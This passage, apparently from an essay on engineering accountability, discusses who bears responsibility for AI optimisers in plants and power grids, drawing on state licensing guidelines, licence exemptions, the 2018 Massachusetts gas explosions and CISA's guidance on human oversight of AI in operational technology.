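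Responsible charge fits the engineers who configure the optimiser much better. They have weeks to set its constraints and test it against known relationships, as the team in the commercial cooling trials did. They can also review samples of its decisions. If 1% of decisions are bad, an engineer who reviews 20 random decisions a week has a 91% chance of seeing at least one bad decision within 12 weeks. For a dangerous error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, the chance is only about 2%, although software that acts every five minutes would make that error roughly every five weeks. Sampling can reveal frequent errors, but rare dangerous ones call for operating limits and independent protective devices.

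The operator still has duties, such as responding to alarms and stopping the software when something looks wrong. Where recommendations are less frequent, the operator can come close to having responsible charge. TenneT's operators go through new switching strategies with the developers before using them, which is much more like working with an intern than approving a recommendation every five minutes.

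### Full responsibility, however much the AI did

State licensing boards, unlike NSPE, can discipline engineers. North Carolina's board approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* in July 2025. Under the guidelines, a licensed engineer keeps complete responsibility "regardless of the degree of AI assistance". The engineer must have the authority to change or reject the work at every stage, use only data that a licensee has verified, keep detailed records of inputs and outputs, and be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

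An engineer could meet that last requirement for the newsvendor order of 109 units with a pocket calculator. Nobody could use one to reproduce the output of the neural networks that choose cooling settings, so a strict reading would exclude those networks from licensed work. A more practical reading would let the engineer confirm by other means that a setting is safe, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. For example, an engineer can run a switching plan through ordinary grid software and check the line loadings. This standard seems sensible for safety, though the guidelines don't clearly adopt it, and such a check doesn't show that the plan is the cheapest.

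Other boards ask for less. In Texas, the *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, 2024) treats AI like any other software tool. Engineers must review its output and are responsible for whatever they seal, and the board saw no need for new rules. In Idaho, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, 2026) passes on a statement from NCEES, the national council of licensing boards, calling for independent checks before anyone uses an AI's output. The board notes that this isn't yet part of the state's law or rules.

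### Engineers who need no licence

North Carolina's guidelines apply to licence holders. The state had almost 34,000 licensed engineers in 2025, according to NCEES's *Squared* (2026). More than half lived outside the state. Many engineers who work for manufacturers and utilities are unlicensed because of the industrial exemption.

*Limitations on application of Chapter*, in the North Carolina General Statutes, allows a company that makes a product or provides a public utility service to have its own unlicensed staff do engineering connected with that business, including the design and maintenance of machinery on its property. The company can't offer engineering to the public under this exemption, and a licensed engineer must have responsible charge where the work directly involves public safety. Another exemption covers "services of an operational nature" by employees of manufacturing plants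 and public service corporations, which would normally include the work of control-room operators.

| Person | Licence needed in North Carolina? |
| --- | --- |
| Factory engineer who sets limits for a cooling optimiser | Usually not |
| Utility engineer who sets limits for a grid optimiser | No, but a licensed engineer must have responsible charge if public safety is directly involved |
| Operator who approves the recommendations | Usually not |

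Exemptions are common in the rest of the country too. *After Tragedy, Calls To End License Exemption* (Hamilton, 2019) counts 53 states and territories with some form of exemption, and 16 states that exempt public utilities. Employers have little reason to go beyond the law, and NSPE says the vast majority of engineers in industry and manufacturing get no encouragement to become licensed.

The exemption doesn't free a company from safety regulation or from liability for accidents. But as NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* points out, exempt engineers don't have the same enforceable duties as licensed ones. A plant may therefore employ nobody with a legal duty to put public safety ahead of the schedule. The boards' requirements for independent checks and records also don't bind the people who configure the plant's optimiser.

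### The gas explosions in Massachusetts

A gas accident in September 2018 shows what can go wrong, although it involved simple automatic controls rather than AI. A crew working for Columbia Gas disconnected an old cast-iron main in the Merrimack Valley while the pressure sensors for the system's regulators were still attached to it. As pressure in the old main fell, the regulators opened fully and sent high-pressure gas into people's homes. Fires and explosions killed one person and damaged 131 buildings.

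The gas pressure regulators worked as designed but were measuring the pressure in the wrong pipe. According to *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018), an urgent report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the field engineer who prepared the plans had not looked at the drawings that showed the sensor lines. He didn't think the work affected the department that looked after the regulators, so that department never reviewed it. He had no engineering licence, and Massachusetts did not require one for utility work.

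The NTSB believed that a review by every department and a licensed engineer's seal would probably have prevented the accident. It asked Massachusetts to end the exemption, and ENR, an engineering trade magazine, reports that the state began requiring a licensed engineer's approval after the disaster.

It is unclear how much difference the seal alone would have made. A licensed engineer with the same incomplete drawings could have made the same mistake, though someone whose licence depended on the plans would have had more reason to ask what was missing. Hamilton compares licensing to a seat belt, which reduces the risk of injury but does not eliminate it. ASME (2014), the American mechanical engineers' society, argued, however, that requiring licences in several states burdens engineers and companies without making the public safer.

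Licensing would also help less with an optimiser than with a gas main, because a licence in mechanical engineering doesn't show that its holder can judge a neural network. It also leaves out vendors' developers. NSPE wants anyone who designs, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as licensed engineers. That would extend professional duties to the people who know the software best, but it would need exams that test the right skills.

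### What the security agencies ask of plant owners

Advice for plant owners applies whether or not their engineers have licences. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) deals with systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as those in power stations and water works. It concentrates on machine learning and language models, but owners can also apply it to older statistical and rule-based software. Its main requests are:

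| Subject | What owners should do |
| --- | --- |
| Human oversight | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved; add points where people can intervene; log the AI's decisions separately from those of people and other machines |
| Fallback | Be able to return to conventional automation or manual control; decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be before that happens |
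| Testing | Start on test equipment, then use realistic systems outside production, and only then the live plant |
| Skills | Keep operators able to run the plant by hand; teach them to check the AI against other sensors or their own senses |
| Vendors | Require details of AI features and where the models run; require notice of any sign that the AI can give bad advice; keep control over switching features off |

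Requiring vendors to notify customers of faults could have helped FirstEnergy in 2003, if GE had known about the alarm bug. Such notice is also more useful than a typical liability cap, because it can reach the customer before a loss occurs.

CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly controls equipment, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Google's and Swissgrid's systems act without a person approving each decision, so they depend heavily on other precautions. Google's cooling system has many, including automatic fallback and a local check on every action. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these plants, because they can produce plausible but false information. Models have improved since that advice, but an owner would still need evidence from their own plant before relaxing the rule.

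Owners should also know what share of the AI's alarms are false. Suppose software checks a generator every hour, and a real fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000. The software always detects the fault, but it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the other hours. About 20 of every 21 alarms are then false. If an operator starts to ignore them, that is fairly predictable, and the engineers who chose the alarm threshold should have expected it.

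The agencies write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety of people and property. This rules out blaming the software, but the agencies don't specify which humans are responsible. They tell owners to define the roles of everyone involved, from model developers to end users, partly to avoid confusion after an accident. However, the guidance is voluntary, so owners don't break any rule by ignoring it.

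### Responsibility without time, information or authority

In 2018, a controller at Columbia Gas's monitoring centre in Ohio received high-pressure alarms at 4:04 and 4:05 p.m. and alerted the local team at 4:06, as company procedure required. The first emergency call from a resident came at 4:11. The centre had no means of closing a valve, and the company didn't shut down the regulator until about 4:30. Giving the controller "full responsibility" for the pressure would have changed who took the blame but would not have prevented the explosions.

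The same objection applies to rules that hold an engineer or operator responsible for an AI's output without making sure they can judge it or stop it. Such rules can create a "moral crumple zone". North Carolina's guidelines are the most open to this criticism. They require the engineer to have complete knowledge and the authority to reject the work, but they place no matching duty on the employer and don't mention workload.

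The boards reply that an engineer who wasn't in responsible charge must not seal the work. If a project needs a seal to go ahead, the engineer has real leverage in refusing it, and can show the guidelines to an impatient manager. This works well for a set of plans, where a refusal usually causes a delay of a few days. It works much less well in a control room, because a line stays overloaded while the operator considers the recommendation, and an exempt employee has no seal to withhold.

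CISA and its partners deal with more of the problem by recommending explanations and logs, which give operators information, and a tested way to bypass the AI, which gives them some power to act. The agencies recognise that false alarms tire and distract people. But they don't say how many decisions one person can supervise, or protect an operator who stops the software and turns out to be wrong.

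In *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), who work at a research institute of China Southern Power Grid, propose using language models to help with grid studies. In their design, the AI finds documents, drafts models and runs simulations, while experts approve the critical assumptions, safety limits and final conclusions. The AI may not make operating decisions and must pause for approval at critical steps. The records show who approved what, along with failed runs and rejected assumptions.

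Most usefully, they want comparisons of work with and without AI to include the time people spend checking and correcting its output. If a study takes ten hours by hand, and the AI drafts it in one hour but a proper check takes five, the real saving is four hours. A manager who allows two hours for the whole job leaves the engineer one hour for a five-hour check, and is accountable for what the engineer then misses.

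Meng and colleagues also suggest planting errors, such as outdated rules, wrong units or missing measurements, to see whether the system detects them. Neither the TenneT evaluation nor the chemical-plant experiment tested its operators this way. The proposal is for research, where work can stop for an afternoon while an expert thinks, and they acknowledge that evidence from real engineering use is limited. But a plant owner could use both ideas before putting an operator in charge of an optimiser, by timing how long a sound check takes on the plant's own screens and counting how many planted errors the operator catches at the normal pace of work.
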